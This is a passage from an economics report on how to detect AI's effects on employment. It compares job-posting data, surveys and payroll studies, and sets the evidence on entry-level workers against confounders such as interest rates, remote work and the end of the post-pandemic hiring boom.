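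Brookings points out that investors and colleagues regularly ask managers how AI will save money, which gives managers a reason to credit AI with decisions they would have made anyway. A chief executive looks better attributing a hiring freeze to AI than to over-hiring after the pandemic. The same incentive distorts the reasons firms give for layoffs. Central banks' surveys should be less affected than public announcements because the banks publish totals without naming firms, but a manager who has repeated the AI explanation to shareholders all year may well believe it.

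Other errors would make the surveys miss job losses. If the accounting practice lets a bookkeeper go after losing clients to a rival that uses AI, the owner may blame the lost clients and report that AI had no effect. A firm that closes drops out of the survey. Surveys of existing firms also err in the opposite direction because they leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet, as both Yotzov and colleagues and Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge.

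Much of the expected reduction would also happen without visible job cuts. The Bank of England asked some of the British firms that expected to employ fewer people because of AI how they would make the reduction, and about two-thirds of it was to come from hiring less. One Texas wholesaler told the Dallas Fed that AI probably wouldn't change its current staffing much but "might delay adding workers". Whether such an answer counts as a job loss depends on the question's wording.

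The Census Bureau could test firms' stated hiring plans better than anyone has so far, because it surveys each business every twelve weeks for a year. In January it could ask a firm how many people it expects to hire over the next six months, and how many it would hire without AI. In July it could ask the same firm how many people it hired. Within a year the Bureau would know how far to trust firms' hiring forecasts, though their estimates of hiring without AI would still be guesses.

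## Job postings

Online job postings reflect employers' decisions sooner than payroll or unemployment figures, because researchers can count them by occupation within days. If an accounting practice decides not to replace a junior bookkeeper, for example, the first public sign is the absence of an advertisement. Most American studies since 2022 use counts from either the job site Indeed or the labour-data firm Lightcast.

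### From advertisement to index

Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how the company builds its data:

1. Programs called spiders copy advertisements from job boards and company websites, over 220,000 sources to date. Postings from sites that the spiders visit daily reach customers within 36 hours, though a few arrive up to 14 days late.
2. Software removes duplicates. It compares job title, company and location across sites, and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. Up to 80% of the advertisements are duplicates.
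3. Fixed rules assign each posting to an occupation, and a machine-learning model handles those that no rule fits.
4. Lightcast closes a posting when its web page disappears, or after 120 days at most.

Lightcast counts job advertisements, so its total can differ from the number of vacant jobs. If a hospital advertises for a clerk on March 1 and a job board copies the advertisement a week later, Lightcast counts one posting. If the job is still empty in May and the hospital advertises it on another site, Lightcast counts a second. An advertisement for five clerks counts as one posting.

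Lightcast reclassifies its whole archive every four weeks with its latest software. This keeps old and new postings comparable, but a researcher who downloads the data in March and again in September may find a different history for the same occupation.

Indeed gathers job advertisements from across the internet and removes duplicates. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, this is meant to spare job-seekers from seeing the same job twice, not to produce an exact count. The lab turns the postings visible each day into an index, with February 1, 2020 set to 100. It averages the index over seven days, adjusts it for the season and updates the public file every week. It also publishes an index of new postings, those on the site for seven days or fewer.

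The choice between total and new postings matters for a warning, because

postings online = new postings per day × average days online

If employers post 1,000 clerical jobs a day and leave each up for 30 days, 30,000 are online at any time. If they then post 900 a day but take 33 days to fill each, the total barely changes, to 29,700, although employers are looking for 10% fewer clerks. The daily count of new postings would show the fall at once.

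### Postings and official openings

The official US count of vacancies comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many openings they have. According to *A Vacant Metric* (Mui 2022), a report from the research group Employ America, an opening counts if a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is recruiting from outside. A short Facebook post is enough to meet the last condition.

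Indeed's job postings and the official count of openings follow each other closely over long periods. When the Economic Policy Institute used Indeed's new postings to predict the official count, they accounted for 91% of its variation. The prediction is much less reliable for single months. Between September 2024 and August 2025, it missed the official figure by about 430,000 openings on average, or roughly 6%. In May 2025, postings pointed to a fall of about 240,000 from April, while the official count rose by more than 300,000.

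Some of those misses may be errors in JOLTS, the official survey, whose response rate fell from 58% in the summer of 2019 to 32% in the summer of 2023, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog (2023). JOLTS also has no figures by occupation, so it can't show whether vacancies for bookkeepers are falling faster than vacancies for electricians. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) adds that federal data on job availability are often late and hard to link with other sources. Postings are therefore the only broad and timely source on vacancies by occupation.

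Studies of AI's effect on jobs depend on the mix of occupations in job postings, which is harder to check than the total number of postings. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) compared each occupation's share of postings with its share of new hires and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but only 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain. The OECD's *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's data with official vacancies in four English-speaking countries and found a considerably better match for regions than for occupations or industries.

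### Four studies that disagree

Economists at three parts of the Federal Reserve and at Indeed have each asked whether postings fell because of AI.

At the Dallas Fed, Dodini and Smith used Anthropic's data on Claude to score occupations by the share of their tasks that AI automates. In Texas, a score 10 points higher was associated with a further 5% fall in an occupation's postings by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025. National data gave similar results. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) also uses Anthropic's scores and Lightcast's postings. It finds that postings for exposed occupations began to fall relative to others before ChatGPT came out, with no clear further break afterwards.

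In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board found no fall in postings at the firms or in the industries that had adopted AI. Indeed's Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but gained the most in the last year of that period.

| Study | What it compares | Measure of AI | Starting point | Result |
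|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodini and Smith | Occupations within the same industry | Share of tasks automated, from Claude use | Release of ChatGPT | Down 8% by early 2025 per 10 points |
| Liberty Street Economics | Occupations across the whole economy | Anthropic's score, above or below 0.2 | Third quarter of 2022, with data from 2018 | Gap opened before ChatGPT, stable after 2023 |
| Liu and Webber | Industries, and firms over time | Reported AI use, or postings that ask for AI skills | September 2023 | No fall |
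| Indeed Hiring Lab | Occupations, without adjustments | Score for exposure to generative AI | May 2022 | Most exposed fell most, then recovered most |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. In June 2026, Indeed's postings for software developers were 27.5% below their February 2020 level but almost 15% above their level in late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent Claude Code. The index, set to 100 in February 2020, had dropped to about 63 by early 2025 and then climbed to 72.5. Indeed's longer comparison starts in May 2022, at the peak of the job market, so any fall measured from then includes the end of the boom.

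The Dallas and New York results can both be right because the size of the fall depends on the starting date. Suppose postings for exposed occupations, relative to the rest, stood at 100 in 2018, 90 when ChatGPT came out and 83 in early 2025. The fall is then 8% measured from ChatGPT's release and 17% measured from 2018, but more than half of the larger fall happened before the release. Dodini and Smith don't discuss whether postings for exposed occupations were already falling relative to the rest before the release, which is the main weakness of their case. The decline they estimate also slowed, with 5 of the 8 points coming in the first year and 3 in the next five quarters, but it didn't stop completely after 2023 as the New York economists report.

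The comparison group also matters. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back, and they employ many people in exposed occupations, so comparing programmers with cooks makes the industry's slump look like an effect of AI. Dodini and Smith instead compare occupations within one industry, such as programmers and receptionists at software companies, and still find the fall. This is the best reason to think that the end of the technology boom isn't the whole explanation. The New York economists compare occupations across the economy and put a programmer with an exposure score of 0.75 in the same group as someone with a score of 0.21, which would blur an effect that grows with exposure. They report similar results with other cut-offs.

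Liu and Webber reach a different result from the other studies mainly because they count all of a firm's or an industry's postings together. If an accounting practice goes from advertising for five bookkeepers and five advisers a year to two bookkeepers and eight advisers, its total doesn't change, but a trained bookkeeper has far fewer jobs to apply for. Liu and Webber acknowledge that their method could hide large falls in some occupations. Their data also begin in September 2023, after much of the fall described in the other studies had happened.

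The study's results also depend on how it measures adoption. For industries, it used the Census Bureau's survey, which covered only 72 industries. Its six-month estimate is that an industry with 10 percentage points more AI use posted 0.3% fewer jobs, but the margin of error runs from 4% fewer to about 3% more, so it could miss a moderate fall. For firms, it counted as adopters those that had asked for AI skills in earlier postings. These estimates are precise, but only 5.5% of firms did so in 2025, and they are unusual. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, half of the top 1% of firms by number of postings had mentioned AI in at least one, while few smaller firms had. A firm that recruits AI specialists is often growing, and its growth could hide any jobs that AI replaces.

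Dodini and Smith sorted firms differently, by how exposed to AI their advertised jobs were before ChatGPT. Established Texas firms with more exposed jobs cut their postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and 8–9% by early 2026. This ranking doesn't depend on whether a firm was later rich enough to hire AI specialists, so it is the better test of displacement, provided that nothing else affected those firms' postings after 2022.

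Dodini and Smith calculate that if the whole gap is due to AI, AI lowered total postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Indeed's data typically missed the official openings count by 6% in a single month, so effects this small could not have been seen in the state's total. They are visible only in a comparison between occupations, where errors that affect all postings equally cancel out. Although Lightcast's data are available within days, Dodini and Smith did not publish their estimate for the end of 2023 until September 2026.

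### The end of the hiring boom

Employers advertised an exceptional number of jobs as economies reopened after the pandemic, especially in technology, and some decline was bound to follow. In Indiana, postings fell by 41% after 2022 for the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI and by 35% for the rest, according to Waldron's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* The 35% is a rough measure of the general decline, so most of the fall in postings for exposed jobs had nothing to do with exposure. Those postings ended about 9% lower than they would have after a 35% fall (1 − 0.59/0.65). Waldron suggests that this difference may also be a reversal of the boom, which was strongest in technology jobs.

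Total US job postings on Indeed in June 2026 were about level with February 2020, as you would expect if the hiring boom had simply reversed. Software postings fell much further, which a simple return to normal doesn't explain. But a firm that hired too many programmers in 2021 may advertise for fewer than usual until enough of them leave, so software postings could stay below their old level for years even if AI had no effect.

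### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that pay off years later, and programmers, engineers and analysts do much of their work on such projects. The increases could therefore have hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others.

The most direct test uses unemployment insurance claims instead of postings. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) calculated the monthly risk of unemployment in 22 groups of occupations from 2015 to October 2025. Occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk than the others, but that advantage began to shrink early in 2022. When they let the effect of interest rates differ with exposure, ChatGPT's release added almost nothing to the model's explanatory power. When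 they left interest rates out, the release seemed to have a large effect. An economist who dates the shock to November 2022 and ignores interest rates will therefore tend to find an AI effect even if there is none.

The Federal Reserve also raised rates between 2015 and 2018, but only the 2022–23 rise was steep, so the test rests largely on a single episode. If high rates were the cause, postings in exposed occupations should recover as rates fall. On Indeed they did, growing more than postings in other occupations between May 2025 and May 2026. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the employment gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates peaked, and that it remained after controlling for interest rates and remote work.

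Those two findings may be compatible. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, so beginners may not have benefited from the recovery. AI or remote work might favour senior programmers over junior ones, but cheaper borrowing would not obviously do so.

### Remote work

Office jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that language models can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between a standard measure of remote work and Eloundou's exposure scores. Remote work also makes beginners harder to train and supervise, so a firm has less reason to hire someone who will be useful only after a year of training.

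Lambert and Schindler used 407 million postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, dated 2017 to 2025, to measure the share that required no more than three years' experience. When they tested AI exposure alone, a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations) was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in that share by 2025. Remote work alone gave about the same result. When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically insignificant. Even a single yes-or-no indicator for remote work made the AI effect insignificant. Firms that had actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021–22 also later advertised fewer junior jobs than similar firms that hadn't. They reach the same conclusion in an August version of the paper.

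Their outcome is the junior share of postings, so the result doesn't directly contradict Dodini and Smith, who count all postings in an occupation. British data allow a closer comparison. Henseke and colleagues matched their nine raters' scores to the official count of new online job adverts, by occupation and local area. The comparison is between the same two points on the exposure ranking as in their study of pay:

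| | Change in new adverts since 2022, more exposed relative to less exposed |
|---|---|
| Without allowing for remote work | About 13% fewer |
| Allowing for remote work | About 10% more, not distinguishable from zero |

When the model includes remote work, the ratings from seven of the nine raters produce a significant increase in postings, and those from the other two produce a small decrease. The British data also have a strong pre-trend. In 2017–19, postings for the more exposed occupations, relative to the others, were roughly 30% higher than just before ChatGPT's release. That difference had disappeared by the third quarter of 2020, in a larger fall than the one since 2022.

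Across British occupations in these data, AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82, so remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82² ≈ 0.67). Any estimate of AI's own effect has to come from the remaining third, which means from unusual occupations that score high on one measure and low on the other. With so few of these occupations, an estimate could miss a real effect or show a false one, so the disappearance of the AI effect after controlling for remote work is weak evidence that AI had none.

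The two explanations may also be connected, because remote work may have made office jobs easier for AI to do. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article on Lambert and Schindler's paper, argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine can read. A hospital whose clerks worked from home in 2020, for example, had to digitize their instructions and records, which are most of what a language model needs to do the work. If so, controlling for remote work would also remove part of AI's effect from the data.

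### AI agents and listed firms

Most of these difficulties come from occupational scores and from the timing of ChatGPT's release. In a paper from late November, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, rely on neither. They study AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by operating other software, and measure each firm's exposure to them from its share price:

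1. They measured the weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They counted the tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in responses that end by calling another piece of software.
2. For each listed American firm, they estimated how its share price moved when agent use grew, over the latest 26 weeks:

 firm's return = α + β × (growth in agent use) + γ × (market return) + error

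3. They checked whether firms with a higher β went on to post fewer jobs on Lightcast than others in their industry.

A firm with a high β tends to gain value when agent use speeds up. If investors expect agents to save the firm money, some of the savings may come from hiring fewer people. Firms with a β one standard deviation higher increased their postings by 2.1% less over the following six months and by 3.2% less over nine. They were also more likely to mention AI agents in later filings, which suggests that β reflects something about agents.

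The economists then fixed each firm's β as of September 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable agent. Before the release, β had no significant relationship with growth in postings. Over the six months after it, postings grew by 4.7% less for each standard deviation increase in β. The shortfall was concentrated in non-senior jobs. In contrast, the New York Fed's economists, whose data end in 2025, found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations had moved together. The occupational scores that most other studies use did little to predict which firms would post fewer jobs.

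The hiring boom, the rise in interest rates and the move to remote work all happened years before September 2025, so they are poor explanations for a gap that opened then. The measure also has weaknesses. An estimate from 26 weeks of share prices is noisy, OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and the matched firms account for only 18% of Lightcast's postings. Investors may also have bid up the shares of firms they already expected to cut costs for other reasons. The health industry had the largest shortfall, 7.5%, which is surprising given how much hospital work agents can't do.

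β is attractive for a warning system because anyone with the data can calculate it at the end of each month, six to nine months before the postings it predicts. Nobody has yet tested whether it works after other events.

### What postings ask people to do

Firms can also respond to AI by rewriting jobs while advertising the same number. An occupational score can't detect this, because it assumes that a clerk's tasks stay the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model read 9.4 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025, list the tasks in each and judge which of them AI could speed up substantially. Average exposure is then

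*E* = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ × *e*ⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is the share of postings for job type *j* and *e*ⱼ is the average exposure of the tasks in those postings. *E* can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, because they take exposed tasks out of the jobs, or both.

Suppose half of a hospital's postings are for clerks, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, at 0.2, so the average is 0.40. Two years later 40% are for clerks, whose postings now score 0.5, and the average is 0.32. The change of −0.08 has three parts:

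- Fewer postings for clerks, at the old scores: −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04
- Rewritten clerks' jobs, at the old shares: 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05
- Both at once: −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01

The changing mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in job postings' exposure to AI since the third quarter of 2023, and rewritten tasks accounted for 39.5%. Among senior jobs, the changing mix accounted for 71%, while both kinds of change mattered for junior jobs. A government that counts only the postings in each occupation would therefore miss the rewritten tasks, which are a good part of how employers are adjusting.

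The average AI exposure of job postings peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. This timing again raises doubt about whether AI caused the decline. Postings are also a weak record of the work people do. A hospital can delete "drafting letters" from a posting because the line is dull, while its clerks go on drafting letters.

### Indices of AI hiring

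Several dashboards track the demand for AI skills, and a reader may take a rise in such an index as a sign that AI is replacing other workers. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, tested this in October on the index from OECD.AI, the OECD's data site on AI, which uses LinkedIn records of hires. The index is a difference between two growth rates:

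index = growth in AI-skilled hiring − growth in all hiring

The OECD.AI index is the growth rate of AI-skilled hiring minus the growth rate of all hiring. Because OECD.AI doesn't publish the two rates, outsiders can't tell whether a positive value reflects a hiring boom or a slump. The index is 7 if AI-skilled hiring grows by 10% and all hiring by 3%, but it is also 7 if AI-skilled hiring stays flat and all hiring falls by 7%.

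Bertamini and colleagues prove that regressing employment on such an index can't establish displacement, however much data there is. Total hiring is part of the index and also drives employment, so the two can move together even when AI has no effect. Publishing total hiring would remove that link, but a shock that hits AI hiring and employment at the same time, as the 2022 technology downturn did, would still confound the result.

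In a regression covering 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024, employment growth was 0.47 percentage points lower where the index was one standard deviation higher. But most of the evidence came from two or three countries, and the smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times that size. In a second sample running to 2025, the relationship disappeared without 2021, the year Europe redesigned its labour force survey. Two versions of the index, downloaded at different times, had a correlation of only 0.45, so a warning based on such an index could later change without an announced revision.

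### How postings mislead

Some job postings advertise positions that employers aren't trying to fill. An employer may leave a posting online after filling the job, as Indeed Hiring Lab acknowledges, or collect applications for a position it has no budget for. These postings distort the trend in an index only if their share changes. For example, if the number of clerk postings stays the same but the share that are real falls from 80% to 70% over two years, the number of jobs on offer falls by 12.5% while the index stays flat.

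The cost of advertising also affects the count. In 2004 the classified-advertising site Craigslist began charging $25 in some cities for job advertisements that had been free. From 2012 an American index of online postings grew much more slowly than official openings, and Craigslist's prices explained about a quarter of the shortfall, according to research that Mui cites. AI tools that write and distribute advertisements could instead raise the count. An employer with one remote job can easily produce a version for each of ten cities, and Lightcast's software could count ten postings because it compares locations when checking for duplicates. Remote jobs are mostly jobs exposed to AI, so this would inflate the count in the occupations where researchers are looking for a fall.

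Gaps in coverage also distort the data on jobs less exposed to AI, which serve as the comparison group. Dodini and Smith note that Lightcast's data under-represent farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services, which are mostly the occupations that AI affects least. If cleaning firms that used to recruit by word of mouth start to advertise online, postings for unexposed jobs rise and exposed jobs appear to lose ground, even if employers want as many office clerks as before. Many hires never involve an advertisement. Mui describes research on JOLTS data which found that 42% of hires took place at employers that had reported no vacancies, partly because the survey counts only openings that exist at the end of the month.

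Comparing postings with hires would reveal some of these distortions. If hospitals post as many clerk jobs as before but hire fewer clerks, either the jobs have become harder to fill or more of the postings are for jobs the hospitals don't intend to fill. Pay would help tell the two apart, since employers who can't find clerks usually offer more.

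## Hiring and employment of entry-level workers

Most of the evidence that AI has begun to reduce employment comes from payroll records and concerns entry-level workers, whom most studies define as people aged 22 to 25. Payroll records show whom firms hired, so they aren't distorted by advertisements for jobs that employers don't intend to fill. Some also give each worker's age.

### Why new hires would show a shock first

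A firm that needs fewer people can dismiss staff, or it can wait for people to leave and not replace them. Waiting requires no severance pay or announcement. If an accounting practice does not refill its junior bookkeeping post, no one is dismissed, but someone who would have been hired, probably a young person, misses out on a job.

Young groups also shrink faster when hiring falls, because people leave them faster. Each year about a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26, even if none of them quits. Suppose that a share *x* of a group leaves every year, that new arrivals used to replace them exactly, and that arrivals then drop by a share *c*. After *t* years the group has shrunk by

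*c* × (1 − (1 − *x*)ᵗ)

A general drop in hiring would show up first among young workers, even if AI were no better at their work than at anyone else's. In a hypothetical example, if half of the young group leaves each year and arrivals drop by 20%, the group is 10% smaller after one year and 17.5% smaller after three. If a tenth of an older group leaves each year, the same drop makes it 2% smaller after one year and about 5% smaller after three.

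AI may also be better at entry-level work than at work that requires experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A language model can learn the rules of double entry from the same textbooks as a new bookkeeper, but a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience also knows her clients' habits, such as which ones tend to lose receipts.

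The Stanford team had a small OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles on how much each relies on codified and tacit knowledge. Since late 2022, young workers' employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Once the team controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, the pattern for young workers is not statistically significant, but the pattern for older workers remains.

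How much warning this gives depends on why the young are affected first. If the main reason is turnover, losses among older workers should follow slowly, but if it is codified knowledge, those losses may not come until AI can also replace experience.

### The Stanford payroll study

ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They group occupations into fifths by Eloundou's AI exposure scores and track employment in each fifth by age.

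Across all ages they see no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% compares those two changes:

shortfall = 1 − (1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

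Young workers in occupations exposed to AI hold 11% fewer jobs than in November 2022, and 19% fewer than they would if their employment had grown as fast as that of their less-exposed peers. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from job growth among those peers, and some of that growth may be young people who took less-exposed jobs because they couldn't find exposed ones.

Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in young workers' jobs in those occupations removes less than half a percent of all jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.0046), so an official who looked only at total employment would miss the loss.

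Older workers show no comparable gap. The table gives the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, for firms that have been in the records since 2018. The second column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Gap, no controls (percentage points) | Gap, allowing for education (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 ± 7.1 | −9.1 ± 10.4 |
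| 26–30 | −4.8 ± 6.5 | −4.5 ± 10.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 ± 5.9 | −1.5 ± 10.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 ± 6.1 | +1.3 ± 9.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 ± 6.3 | 0.0 ± 7.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 ± 5.7 | −2.9 ± 6.7 |

To find out whether firms were hiring fewer young people or losing more of them, the team counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where they hadn't been the month before, and a separation when one disappeared. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and exposure level. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, while the hiring rate fell more in the highly exposed ones. This rules out a rise in total departures but not in layoffs, because separations include people who quit. If fewer people quit because jobs are scarce, layoffs could rise without changing the total.

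The losses are larger where people use AI to do tasks (automation) than where they use it for help (augmentation). One regression included total usage and each occupation's automation and augmentation shares, which came from Anthropic's usage logs. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in the automation share was associated with a fall in employment of about 10%. The fall was 3.6% for those aged 26 to 30 and under 1% for those over 40. The augmentation share had no clear link to young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth, 2.4% per standard deviation, for people in their forties.

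A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the usage data come from 2025 and later, so they show how people used AI after much of the decline had happened. The relationship for young workers still held when the team replaced the first set of logs with three later sets.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth also fell more in states where people use Claude more, with a drop of about 19% in the highest-use states and the smallest drop in the lowest-use states. The states may differ in other ways, such as the number of technology firms they have. Excluding technology firms barely changes the national gap, which also remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work.

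### Education, earlier trends and the sample

Controlling for education halves the estimate for young workers, from 17.9 points to 9.1, and the smaller figure is only marginally significant. In a slightly different sample, limited to firms present since 2021, the estimate drops from 19.3 to 5.9 and could be zero. Exposure and education overlap too much to tell from these data which figure is right. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation.

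Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is closer to the truth. If graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer. Exposed young workers also fared worse in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so education can't be the whole explanation. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. A new graduate's prospects may therefore depend less on how exposed her occupation is than the headline result suggests.

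The gap was also changing before ChatGPT's release. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking around mid-2020. They lost all of that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and about 17 more points by June 2026. The decline averaged roughly 5 points a year both before and after the release, so its pace shows no sign of a change in November 2022.

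The Stanford team replies that a correction of the pandemic boom should have ended in late 2022, when exposed occupations returned to their 2018–19 level. Instead, the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument that the boom wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't identify what drove the later decline. Firms that hired too many people in 2021 could also have cut back too far.

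Compared with the national workforce, the ADP sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops and restaurants, and too many people in exposed occupations. Its employment also grows faster than the country's because it includes only firms that survive the whole period. The team compared the sample with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey, for 2022 to 2024. Each gap below is the change for the most exposed fifth minus the change for the least exposed fifth, among workers aged 22 to 25.

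| Sector | Share of young workers' jobs, national survey | Share, ADP | Gap, national survey (points) | Gap, ADP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
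| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| All sectors | 100% | 100% | −1.9 | −13.2 |

The national gap of 1.9 points could be due to chance. ADP's data and the national survey agree almost exactly on professional, information and financial firms. They disagree most on hospitals, schools and public agencies, where young people's AI-exposed jobs grew much faster than their unexposed ones in the survey. Young hospital clerks may therefore be doing better than ADP's data suggest.

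ADP's mix of industries explains little of the difference. Weighting its five sector gaps by the national shares gives a total gap of about 11 points instead of 13. Part of the difference may be an error in the survey, because the Census Bureau revised its population weights for 2024. Counting respondents without weights widens the national gap to 4.2 points and cuts the positive gap in education, health and public administration to 11.2 points. Young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may also have found similar jobs at employers outside the sample, in which case the 19% overstates the harm.

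### Three headline figures

The study's headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the method changed along with the data, so the six-point increase does not necessarily show a steady worsening.

| Data up to | Headline | Method behind the headline | Same measure as the 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | Regression that allows for shocks to each firm | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Regression that allows for shocks to each firm | No figure |
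| June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of growth | 19% |

On the simple comparison, the gap still widened clearly, from 15% to 19% in eleven months, or about a third of a percentage point a month.

The regression has become less reliable. It compares occupations within the same firm, so that job cuts across a struggling company aren't mistaken for an effect of AI. Since the first version, the team has improved how it matches ADP's job titles to exposure scores and has filled in occupation codes missing from about 30% of records. With the original sample rules, the estimated fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 11.7 log points in the first version and is now 5.3, which is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 and remains significant. With looser rules, both estimates are significant,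 at 6.8 and 11.3. Oddly, the most exposed fifth now shows a smaller effect than the next fifth under both sets of rules.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also updates the main charts every month on a public dashboard that covers 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. Young software developers and customer service workers have lost many jobs since ChatGPT's release, while young home health aides have gained them. In the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 3.8% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grows by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth.

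Those charts cover firms with five years of records, and the lab moves the five-year window forward each month. The set of firms therefore changes slightly with every release, so small month-to-month changes may come from the sample. If the lab keeps this rule, its baseline month, November 2022, will drop out of the window in late 2027.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the decline should be concentrated at firms that use it. Two studies that test this disagree. One, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, uses American résumés and job postings. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was mainly in the occupations most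 exposed to AI, and employers increasingly removed exposed tasks from junior postings.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and employment. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software developers and office clerks. Early-career jobs declined in Denmark much as they did in the United States. Young workers' share of employment in these occupations, about 8%, fell by roughly 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024.

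But the share fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. The data rule out an extra fall of more than about 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the national decline (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of it. Hiring, separations and total hours didn't change either, even at workplaces that also bought their own chatbot and trained people to use it.

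Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies define an adopter. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identify adopters by job postings that ask for generative AI skills, which picks out a small and unusual group of firms that may be changing in many ways at once. Humlum and Vestergaard ask workers what their employers do, which covers ordinary firms but makes adopters harder to distinguish from non-adopters, because about 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them on the job.

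Both designs miss some of the ways AI could reduce hiring. A hospital that stops hiring clerks because it expects to buy an AI system next year still counts as a non-adopter, and Humlum and Vestergaard name such anticipatory freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline. An accounting practice that loses clients to a rival with better AI software would also count as a non-adopter. In both cases the comparison group loses jobs because of AI, which shrinks the measured effect. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, so they can't show the effects of the more capable agents released since then.

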